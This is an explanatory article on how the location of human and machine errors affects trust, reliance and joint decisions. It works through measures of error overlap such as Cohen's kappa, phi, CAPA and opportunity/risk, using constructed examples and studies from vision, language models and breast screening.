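# How the location of machine errors affects trust and joint decisions

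## Error rate and error location

People now make many decisions with help from machines. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, and a lawyer asks a large language model such as ChatGPT a question. Buyers and researchers usually judge such systems by accuracy, the share of cases they get right. Accuracy does not show which cases a machine gets wrong, or whether the person using it would have got the same ones wrong.

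The *error rate* of a decision maker, human or machine, is the share of cases it gets wrong. Its *error location* is which cases, or which kinds of case, those are. When a human and a machine answer the same set of cases, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | Both right | Only the human right |
| **Human wrong** | Only the machine right | Both wrong |

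Cases in the bottom right cell are *joint errors*. The human's error rate fixes the total of the bottom row and the machine's error rate fixes the total of the right-hand column, but the two rates do not determine the number of joint errors.

### Two machines with the same accuracy

A constructed example with 1,000 cases shows how much can depend on whether the human and the machine err on the same cases. A human errs on 100. Machine A errs on the same 100, and machine B errs on 100 others. All three are 90% accurate.

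| | Human with machine A | Human with machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 800 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 100 |
| Only the machine right | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 |
| Oracle choice | 90% | 100% |

*Oracle choice* is a hypothetical rule that picks the correct answer whenever either the human or the machine has it. Its accuracy is 1 minus the share of joint errors, so it is 90% with machine A and 100% with machine B. These machines have the most and fewest joint errors that the error rates allow. If the machine's errors were independent of the human's, the machine would fail on about a tenth of the human's 100 errors, giving about 10 joint errors and an oracle accuracy of 99%. *Error overlap* is the extent to which joint errors exceed that chance figure, and measures such as Cohen's kappa put it on a scale.

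In practice, no oracle is available to pick the right answer when the human and machine B disagree. They disagree on 200 cases and each is right in half of them, so a person who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would average 90% again. Only someone who can tell, case by case, whose answer to take can gain the ten points between A and B. *Complementarity*, in which the human and the machine together do better than either alone, therefore requires more than errors that fall on different cases.

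When a human works with machine B on yes-or-no questions, each mistake by either one immediately shows up as a disagreement, which marks 200 cases for a second look. The human and machine A never disagree on such questions, so nothing flags their 100 shared mistakes.

### Why an average misleads a user

The 90% in the example is an average over 1,000 cases, while a user faces one case at a time. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds an economic model in which users care about the system's reliability on the present task but typically see only an overall score. He illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are the tasks a system has mastered. Half the spans are 2 metres long and safe, half are 8 metres long and dangerous, and an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span,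 weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. The two averages differ because the engineer counts every span once, whatever its length. A test that drew tasks in the proportions in which users meet them would avoid this distortion, but its average would still not show which tasks are dangerous.

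AI systems with such unevenness are usually called *jagged*, meaning that they succeed at tasks most people find hard and fail at tasks most people find easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a standard example: Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only 50.1% right. People get 90.1%, according to a summary of the report by the United Nations University (UNU). In November 2026, the commentator thezvi made a similar complaint about a newer OpenAI model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Based on personal impression rather than measurement, the review says that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

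Jaggedness concerns error location, measured against human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an index that separates jaggedness from the general level of performance. Morris and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results across tasks. A model that beats or trails people by the same margin on every task scores 0. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert humans in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, for an index of 0.91. Two tasks are far too few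 to describe a model, and the paper gives these numbers only to illustrate the method. Because the index compares kinds of task, it cannot show whether a person and a model fail on the same individual cases, as the human and machine A do.

### Trust and reliance

Error location may affect what people think of a machine as well as what they can achieve with it. *Trust* is a person's belief that a system will perform well. *Reliance* is what the person does with the system, such as accepting its answers, delegating to it or paying to use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar distinction between attitude and observable behaviour in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, and note that a person may think little of a system but still have to rely on it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, found that students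 trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, partly because they faced fewer social barriers in turning to a machine.

Experimenters have measured "trust" in several ways, and the results need not agree even for the same person and the same machine.

How well trust ratings predict behaviour depends heavily on what the questionnaire asks. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approval decision before and after talking to an AI system. Of the kinds of trust they rated, only trust in the system's competence predicted the later decision after controlling for the earlier one, and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.040). *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a three-item trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. People may not act on their intentions, however, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*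 (2023), a survey of user studies, found discrepancies between self-reports and behaviour in several of them.

Well-informed users of machines A and B would each estimate their machine's accuracy at 90%. They would be exactly right, but the estimate would not help them decide when to overrule the machine.

Error overlap distorts agreement with advice as a measure of reliance, even though agreement looks more objective. On yes-or-no questions, a human who never saw the machine's answers would agree with machine A in all 1,000 cases and with machine B in 800. An experimenter who treated agreement as reliance would report 100% and 80%, when the true figure is zero for both. Raees and Papangelis also note that agreement alone does not show whether the advice changed a person's judgement or merely matched it. The remedy is to record the person's answer both before and after the advice, and 20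 of the 22 papers in their review used a multi-step procedure. Weight of advice, one measure that needs the earlier answer, expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the machine's. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that researchers who had treated this as an objective measure of trust were measuring reliance, and that trust should be measured with questionnaires.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), participants bid money to use an AI tool that would earn them 50 cents if it drew a diagram correctly. A bid depends on how likely the person thinks the tool is to succeed, but also on how willing they are to take risks. Whether participants had seen the tool fail on easy or hard diagrams did not significantly affect their bids, but it did affect how their ratings of AI's usefulness changed.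 This difference may be partly because the rating questions were about AI in general (one item was "Using AI increases my productivity"), while the bids concerned one tool and one kind of task.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is often more limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations with language models show what users wrote next but reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions.

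### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

A person choosing between machines A and B as a partner must choose between errors they can foresee and errors they can correct. Machine A fails on the same cases as the person. Someone who knows their own weak spots can foresee these errors but cannot correct them, because they do not have the right answer either. Machine B fails on cases the person gets right, so the person could correct every one of its errors. However, these are the errors the person least expects, and a machine that gets something simple wrong may lose its user's confidence on everything else.

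Anthis and colleagues describe a tradeoff in making AI systems human-like. Such systems are easier to predict, because users can apply what they know about other people, but they may also add less. If a human and an AI system have the same factual knowledge and recall, the pair may do no better on a knowledge test than either would alone. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that systems that fail unpredictably are hard to fit into human groups.

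An unfamiliar pattern of errors can still be predictable, though. Anthis and colleagues give the example of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but incapable of language. People rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. Much of the dilemma therefore depends on the empirical question of whether people can learn where a given machine fails.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay published in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2025, Schneier and Sanders argued that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, so someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next. They also increase with fatigue, and people often admit when they don't know something. Institutions have adapted to such mistakes.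 Hospital staff, for example, count the instruments after surgery, and casinos rotate their dealers. Language models, in Schneier and Sanders's account, err at seemingly random times and not around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The models are also, in their account, as confident when wrong as when right.

The essay reports no experiment, and one of its claims could be false while another is true. A machine's errors might be strange to people and still follow a pattern. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures that require repeated looking, such as tracing one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% without tools. Its failures are strange by human standards but not scattered, since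 it scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found a pattern in errors that look absurd individually. When a user says that the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, models tend to recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Across 1,145 questions built on impossible or self-defeating plans, the best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and models did worse when questions contained more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made a model fail, so the rates do not describe everyday use. The results also complicate the claim about confidence. One model, GLM-5.1, pointed out the flaw in the plan but still helped with it in 44.0% of its answers, so an attentive reader had a warning. In another 28.6%, it raised no objection.

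Some inconsistency does seem real. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a November 2026 test in which researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. That figure does not separate tasks the agent always fails from tasks it fails occasionally, so it does not show how much of the failure is random. When a machine gets the same case right on one run and wrong on another, a user can at best learn how likely it is to fail on that case.

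Schneier and Sanders proposed two remedies. One is to engineer models whose mistakes are more human-like, for instance by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily in training. If this led a machine to fail on the same cases as people, it would move the machine from B towards A in the constructed example, and the person would have fewer chances to correct it. Changing only the form of a mistake, so that people can recognise it sooner, would not have this drawback. The other remedy is to build new checks suited to machines, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would not tolerate. How well this works depends on the kind of error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides model errors into a systematic part and a part that varies between attempts. Repeated questioning can average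 out the varying part, but if a model recommends walking to the car wash under every wording, the combined answer will still be wrong.

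## How error overlap is measured

Researchers measure error overlap by giving the human and the machine the same cases, marking each answer right or wrong, and counting the cases in each of the four cells described earlier. Most measures combine those four counts into one number, and a few also depend on which wrong answer each gave.

One constructed set of 1,000 cases serves as the example throughout:

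| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| **Human wrong** | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 cases, the human is 85% accurate, the machine is 90% accurate, and both are wrong on 30. If their errors were independent, the machine would fail on a tenth of the human's 150 errors, which is 15 cases. The pair therefore makes twice as many joint errors as expected by chance. Oracle choice, which picks the correct answer whenever either gives it, would still be right in 97% of cases.

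### Agreement in correctness

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two are both right or both wrong. In the example, this is 810 of 1,000 cases, or 81%.

Nearly all of the 81% agreement in the 1,000-case example follows from the two deciders' accuracies. Given those accuracies, they must agree on at least 75% of cases, and they would agree on 78% if their errors were independent. Similarly, two deciders who are each 95% accurate each err on 5% of cases, so they must agree on at least 90% even if they never err on the same case. With independent errors they would agree on 90.5% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so a reader who sees "91% agreement" learns almost nothing about whether the two fail together.

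### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that takes chance agreement into account. They wanted to know whether neural networks that recognise objects in images use the same strategy as people, which accuracy alone could not tell them. Their measure, error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

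κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement in correctness. The chance agreement, p_exp, comes from the two accuracies a1 and a2:

p_exp = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

The first term is the chance that two independent deciders are both right, and the second is the chance that they are both wrong. Kappa is the difference between observed and chance agreement, divided by the difference between perfect and chance agreement. In the example, p_exp is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.22, or about 0.14.

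A kappa of 1 means that the two deciders err on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that their errors overlap as often as expected by chance. Machine B from the previous section never erred on the same case as its user, yet its kappa is −0.11, not −1. With two error rates of 10%, chance produces joint errors in only 1% of cases, so having none puts kappa only slightly below zero. Kappa can reach −1 only if both deciders are right exactly half the time, always on opposite cases. For accurate deciders, a value just below zero may therefore mean that they share no errors.

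The highest possible kappa also depends on the error rates. In the 1,000-case example, the human makes 150 errors and the machine makes 100, so the machine must be right on at least 50 of the cases the human gets wrong. Kappa is highest when all 100 of the machine's errors fall on cases the human also gets wrong. The two then agree on 95% of cases, and kappa is 0.17 / 0.22, or about 0.77.

Kappa also provides only limited evidence about strategy. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Two decision makers can fail on the same cases for different reasons, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. Errors can also coincide for trivial reasons. People tend to make more errors as they tire, so if every participant sees the images in the same order, their late errors will coincide whatever the late images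 show. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the order for each participant.

### Excess joint error and phi

Kappa has no units, which makes it hard to connect to a decision. Excess joint error is easier to interpret. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study of people and models judging the same safety-related material, define it as the share of cases that both get wrong minus the product of the two error rates. In the example, 3% minus 1.5% leaves 1.5 percentage points, or 15 cases in 1,000. (Kappa's numerator is exactly twice this, because when both error rates are fixed, each additional joint error comes with an additional case that both get right.)

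Shi and colleagues show how excess joint error reduces the share of cases where only one of the two is right. If the errors were independent, only the human would be right on 8.5% of cases and only the machine on 13.5%. The excess of 1.5 points lowers these figures to 7% and 12%. With both accuracies fixed, each point of excess joint error reduces by one point what an oracle could gain by choosing between the two.

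The drawback is that the size of the excess depends on how many errors there are. Two deciders who are each 99% accurate and err on exactly the same cases have an excess joint error of only 0.99 points. That is less than in the example, where most of the errors are not shared. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two right-or-wrong records, removes this dependence by dividing the excess by the standard deviations of both records:

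φ = 0.015 / √(0.85 × 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

When the two accuracies are equal, phi and kappa are identical. When they differ, phi is slightly further from zero. Here phi is 0.140 and kappa is 0.136. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out because earlier work had found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. The usual objection, that two raters can correlate perfectly while one always gives higher scores, applies less to right-or-wrong records, where phi reaches 1 only if the two deciders err on exactly the same cases.

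Kappa and phi diverge when the human and the machine differ greatly in accuracy. For a human who is 95% accurate and a machine that is 60% accurate, kappa cannot exceed 0.15 and phi cannot exceed 0.28, even if the machine fails on every case that the human gets wrong. Reporting either number without the accuracies could make their errors look almost unrelated.

### How accuracy and sample size affect kappa

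Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examined how far kappa is independent of accuracy. Besides the cap, they point out two awkward cases. If both deciders are perfect, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined. If only one is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other does, and the same holds if only one is always wrong. If a set contained only questions that a machine gets wrong, the machine would therefore have a kappa of 0 with any person who got some of them right, simply because of how the questions were chosen.

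Kappa's dependence on accuracy matters most when researchers compare pairs. People in vision experiments tend to have similar accuracies, while many models are much more or less accurate than people. Human pairs then have a higher maximum possible kappa, so researchers would expect them to have higher kappas than human–machine pairs even before looking at individual images.

To make the number easier to interpret, Klein and colleagues describe a simple copying process. Suppose that a machine copies the human's outcome, right or wrong, on some share of cases, and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two have equal accuracy, kappa equals the copied share. If not, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies:

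κ = p_copy × (1 − Σ P1²) / (1 − Σ P1·P2)

P1 holds the shares of right and wrong outcomes for the decider whose outcomes are copied, P2 holds those for the copier, and each sum runs over right and wrong. In the 1,000-case example, the machine would have to copy 11.8% of the human's outcomes to produce the table, and the human would have to copy 16.7% of the machine's. The copying is hypothetical, and neither needs to have seen the other's answers. The first figure equals the machine's error rate on cases the human gets wrong (20%) minus its error rate on cases the human gets right (8.2%). The second equals the human's error rate on cases the machine gets wrong (30%) minus the human's error rate on cases the machine gets right (13.3%). Phi is the geometric mean of these two differences.

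The factor equals 1 whenever the decider being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers comparing several machines with people choose cases on which people are right about half the time. Kappa then equals the copied share, however accurate each machine is. As a looser general rule, they recommend aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and not going above 90%.

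Estimates of error consistency are also noisy, but until Klein and colleagues' paper, researchers had mostly reported them without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the cases, with replacement, keeping each human answer paired with the machine answer to the same case. They then recalculate kappa, repeat the process many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To help researchers plan experiments, they also simulate data from the copying model. With a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 cases, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between humans and machines that one influential benchmark had reported. They suggest at least 1,000 cases per decision maker. Small samples near perfect accuracy also pull the estimate down, because some resampled sets contain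 no errors by one of the two decision makers, and those sets count as 0.

The 1,000-case example shows why so many cases are needed. A standard large-sample formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.21 around its kappa of 0.14. With the same proportions but only 160 cases, the number in some of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, the interval would be about −0.05 to 0.33. That sample would contain about five joint errors, so one or two more or fewer would change kappa considerably.

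Klein and colleagues then applied the bootstrap to that benchmark, known as modelvshuman, which compares 52 image models with people on distorted pictures. The results still supported the main conclusion that people are more consistent with one another than the models are with people. The ranking of the models was much less secure, and no model's interval was separate from those of its neighbours. The order was still fairly stable overall. The average rank correlation between the original and resampled rankings was 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models apart from the leader could have been second. The Brain-Score intervals are rougher because the leaderboard does not keep the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to estimate the spread from simulations.

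### Whether the wrong answers match

All the measures so far treat joint errors alike, whether or not the two wrong answers match. A person shown a picture of a cat may call it a dog while the machine calls it a lorry. Both are wrong, but the disagreement warns the person that there is a mistake. If both say "dog", the person gets no such warning.

Misclassification agreement measures how often the human and the machine gave the same wrong answer in their joint errors, again corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) use it alongside error consistency. Suppose the 1,000 cases are pictures in four categories, the human and the machine gave the same wrong category in 18 of their 30 joint errors, and each spread its wrong answers evenly over the four categories. They agreed on 60% of the joint errors, chance agreement is 25%,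 and misclassification agreement is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47.

The two measures can diverge. Xu and colleagues found that error consistency between people was similarly high for blurred pictures and for pictures covered in random noise, but people agreed much more on the wrong answer for the noisy pictures. When contrast was severely reduced, people got the same pictures wrong but named different objects.

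Misclassification agreement is imprecise when it is calculated from few cases. In the example, it uses only 30 of the 1,000 cases, and three more or three fewer matching answers would have changed it to 0.60 or 0.33. It also depends on the number of categories, because the chance correction ignores that a wrong answer can never be the true category. With K equally common categories, two deciders who picked wrong categories at random would still score about 1/(K − 1)², which is 0.11 with four categories and almost 0 with the 16 in Xu and colleagues' data. With two categories, the score is always 1 because there is only one way to be wrong, so the measure is useless for yes-or-no questions.

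*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for comparing language models that includes both right and wrong answers. It raises two objections to error consistency. First, two models that fail on the same half of the cases count as perfectly consistent, even if they always give different wrong answers. (The paper's own example is two models that are always wrong, but kappa is undefined in that case.) Second, error consistency uses only a model's top answer and discards the probabilities it assigns to each option. If one model gives the two options of a question probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models are almost identical but have different top answers.

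Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, keeps the form of kappa and changes both ingredients. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, add up the products over all options, and average the sums over all questions. The result is how often the two would agree if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement becomes

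c_exp = p̄1·p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where p̄1 and p̄2 are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Where everyone finds the same wrong option tempting, two unrelated models can exceed this baseline.

People normally give one answer, not a list of probabilities. CAPA can still handle single answers if the chosen option receives a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the 1,000-case example, with four options and 18 matching wrong answers, observed agreement is 0.798 and chance agreement is 0.77, so CAPA is 0.12. It would be 0.04 if none of the wrong answers matched and 0.17 if all 30 did. Kappa is 0.14 in all three situations. With two options and single answers, CAPA and kappa are the same.

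When CAPA uses probabilities, a model may score low even against an exact copy of itself. If the model gives 80% to the correct option of every two-way question, the score is 0, because observed and chance agreement are both 0.68. That score makes sense if the two copies draw their answers at random from these probabilities, because their errors would then be independent. But it is misleading if a product always shows the most likely answer, because both copies would then give identical answers.

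### The shares that matter for joint decisions

To combine human and machine answers, a team needs to know which is right when they differ, and kappa and phi don't show this. Shi and colleagues start from the two cells in which only one is right, and take the machine's answer as the default. The share of cases in which the human is right and the machine wrong, 7% in the example, is the *opportunity*, because switching to the human's answer would correct an error. The share in which the machine is right and the human wrong, 12%, is the *risk*, because switching would introduce an error.

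A deferral rule, which sends some cases to the human, gains one correct answer for each case it sends that only the human gets right (the opportunity) and loses one for each that only the machine gets right (the risk). Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, only the human is right on 70 and only the machine is right on 120. If the rule sends 50 of the 70 and 20 of the 120, accuracy rises from the machine's 90% to 93%. If it sent every case, accuracy would fall to the human's 85%. Oracle choice would send all of the opportunity and none of the risk. Its gain over the more accurate source always equals the smaller of the two shares, which is 7 percentage points here.

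Shi and colleagues also split human accuracy by whether the machine was right. In the example, the human is right on 70 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong (70%) and on 780 of the 900 it gets right (86.7%). The 70% measures how useful a human check is when the machine fails.

The split becomes important once people see the machine's answers. Suppose that people who see the answers are right on 95% of the cases the machine gets right but on only 40% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%, but they become less useful as a check on the machine. The opportunity falls from 7% to 4%, and the accuracy of oracle choice falls from 97% to 94%.

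### Choices that change the result

That example also shows why it matters when researchers collect the human answers. Kappa between the human and the machine rises from 0.14 to 0.54 after people see the machine's answers, although the machine has not changed. An overlap figure based on assisted answers therefore combines the errors people would have made anyway with those they adopted from the machine. Only answers given before people see the machine's output can show which errors they would have made anyway. Comparing the two conditions also requires similar groups of people. Shi and colleagues collected assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned participants at random, so they describe the differences as observational.

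Researchers also choose whether to compare the machine with one person or with a committee. Suppose that 100 of the human's 150 errors in the main example are on cases that almost everyone gets wrong, and the other 50 are individual slips. A large committee that votes would correct the slips but still make the other 100 errors. If 25 of the 30 joint errors are among those 100, kappa rises from 0.14 to 0.17, even though no individual has changed an answer. Geirhos and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons for pooling participants' answers before measuring consistency. The average of individual people's kappas better describes one user, while a committee's kappa describes a workplace that decides by vote.

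Differences in committee size can also distort a comparison. Shi and colleagues used the most common answer of three raters, but on one set of factual questions, the unassisted group also included some answers collected earlier. It therefore had 7.26 answers per question, against about 3.15 in the assisted groups. Larger groups vote more accurately, and the difference in size alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the earlier answers. They found a similar problem in the software that read the answers. On another set of questions, it rejected 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their format, but only 0.08% in one assisted condition, where the interface controlled what people could enter.

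Mistakes in the reference answers, which researchers use to mark both the human and the machine, can create false overlap. If the human and the machine are both right but the reference answer is wrong, both are marked wrong on the same case. Two perfect deciders marked against an answer key with 5% mistakes would each appear 95% accurate and have a kappa of 1. Fewer mistakes can also distort kappa. If 15 of the 30 joint errors in the example came from a faulty key, correcting them would reduce kappa from 0.14 to 0.04. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets with at least 90% accurate reference answers, which is strict for such collections but still allows up to 100 faulty answers in 1,000. Checking the joint errors by hand first is a precaution that takes little work, since there are usually few of them.

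The selection of cases affects every measure, because people and machines both find some cases harder than others. Suppose neither the human nor the machine ever errs on the easy half of the cases, and each errs independently on 20% of the hard half. Each then has an overall error rate of 10%, but they share errors in 2% of cases instead of the 1% expected by chance, and kappa is 0.11. Among the hard cases alone, kappa is 0. A user who meets this mixture at work does face the extra joint errors, but they are weak evidence that the machine processes images as people do, because they show only that both did better on the easy half.

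Xu and colleagues group distorted pictures by how much each distortion lowers human accuracy, then compare people and models within each group. They exclude pictures so distorted that people can only guess, because even two people then show little agreement in their errors. For the same reason, they divide each model's error agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same kind of picture. A human–machine kappa of 0.3 would be low where two people reach 0.6, but close to the human level where they reach 0.35.

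Datasets built to leave room for improvement have their own bias. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to add. The opportunity they measured would be smaller in routine work that the machine nearly always gets right.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two err on the same cases more often than chance? | Kappa or phi, with both accuracies and a confidence interval | 0.14 |
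| How many more cases does neither get right than chance would produce? | Excess joint error | 1.5 points |
| When both are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer? | Misclassification agreement | 0.47, if 18 of 30 match |
| Do they give the same answers, right or wrong, more often than chance? | CAPA | 0.12, if 18 of 30 match |
| What could a perfect choice between them add? | The smaller of opportunity and risk | 7 points |
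| How often would the human be right when the machine fails? | Human accuracy on the machine's errors | 70% |

Kappa is the most common of these measures in research on machine vision, but it is a poor guide to what a team could achieve. Two deciders with the same kappa as the pair in the example (0.14) but 99% accuracy each could gain less than one point from oracle choice, because they make so few errors. The four counts take up no more space than a single coefficient, and a reader can use them to calculate every measure in the table except the two that depend on which wrong answers the deciders gave.

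## Why human and machine errors coincide, and how often

Two decision makers can make the same errors without influencing each other. A radiologist and a program that independently examine the same X-rays will both tend to miss a tumour hidden by dense tissue and find one that stands out. They make more joint errors than would be expected by chance because some X-rays are harder to read than others.

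### Shared difficulty

Let h(x) be the probability that the human fails on case x, and m(x) the probability that the machine does. Assume that the two fail independently on each case, so that once the case is known, the human's answer gives no further clue to the machine's. The chance that both fail on case x is then h(x) × m(x), and the average over all cases is

P(both fail) = P(h) × P(m) + Cov(h, m)

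P(h) and P(m) are the human and machine error rates, and their product is the joint error rate expected by chance. The covariance, Cov(h, m), is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative if the machine does relatively well where the human does badly. Shi and colleagues calculate excess joint error by counting cases, and it estimates this covariance as long as neither the human nor the machine had access to the other's answers.

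In a constructed example, 80% of cases are easy for people and 20% are hard. The human errs on 2% of the easy cases and 42% of the hard ones. Machine C has the same error rate on each kind. Machine D does worse than the human on easy cases and much better on hard ones. All three err on 10% of cases overall.

| | Fails on easy cases | Fails on hard cases | Error rate | Joint errors with the human | Oracle choice |
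|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 42% | 10% | – | – |
| Machine C | 2% | 42% | 10% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Machine D | 11.5% | 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The person and machine C are both wrong in 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.42, or 3.6%, of cases. With machine D, both are wrong in 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.115 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.04, or 0.5%. If their errors coincided only by chance, the figure would be 1% with either machine.

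With only two kinds of case, the covariance is the product of four numbers: the share of easy cases, the share of hard cases, and, for the human and the machine separately, the failure rate on hard cases minus the failure rate on easy ones. For machine C, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 2.6 percentage points. For machine D, it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40 × (−0.075), or about −0.5 points. If a machine failed equally often on easy and hard cases, the covariance would be zero, however much the human struggled with the hard ones.

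Even machine C shares only 36% of the human's errors, and its kappa with the human is 0.28. Two people with identical strengths and weaknesses would have the same kappa, because luck partly determines which hard cases each one misses. A kappa far below 1 therefore doesn't prove that two decision makers find different things difficult.

The overlap in errors also depends on the share of easy cases. If 90% of cases were easy, the human and machine C would each err on 6% of cases and both err on 1.8%. They would make fewer joint errors than before, but five times as many as chance predicts, up from 3.6 times. An overlap measured on one set of cases may therefore not hold for another.

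### From duplicate programs to mammograms

The covariance model comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. This relied on the teams making different mistakes. To test this, Knight and Leveson in 1986 ran 27 versions of one program, written by students at two American universities, on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

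Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer, so even teams that work separately tend to fail on the same ones. If all teams have the same difficulty profile, the covariance equals the variance of that difficulty, which cannot be negative, so separate development can at best match the chance figure. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that teams using different methods may find different inputs hard. The covariance can then be negative, and a pair of programs can do better than the chance figure. In the constructed example, machine C fits Eckhardt and Lee's case and machine D fits the one Littlewood and Miller added.

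*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied this reasoning to a person and a machine. The paper studied breast screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Its equations cover missed cancers but not false alarms, which the paper left for later work.

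Their first model follows the official procedure, in which the reader examines the film alone and then looks at the software's marks. A feature escapes attention only if both miss it, and the probability of that is the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance. Strigini and colleagues did not expect the covariance to be zero, because working separately only ensures that the software doesn't affect the reader's chance of missing a feature on a given film. They concluded that software especially good at finding the cancers readers most often miss could be very useful, even if it was much worse at finding the others.

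They then questioned whether readers follow the procedure. A reader may look at the film and the marks together, and an unmarked film may seem safer than it is. Their second model therefore compares the reader's failure rate when the software fails with the rate when it succeeds. The difference, called t(x), shows how closely the reader's success follows the software's on cases of type x:

P(reader fails on x) = P(reader fails on x, given that the software succeeds) + P(software fails on x) × t(x)

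They illustrate the model with invented but realistic numbers. In routine screening, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. On easy cases, readers miss 18% when the software fails and 14% when it succeeds, so t is only 4 points. On difficult cases, they miss 90% and 40%, so t is 50 points. A designer can make the software fail a tenth as often on either kind of case:

| | Cancers the software misses | Cancers the reader misses |
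|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Improved on easy cases | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Improved on difficult cases | 6.7% | 17.1% |

The software with the lowest error rate hardly helps the reader. Improving software on difficult cases removes fewer of its own misses but prevents about eight times as many of the reader's misses (calculated before rounding).

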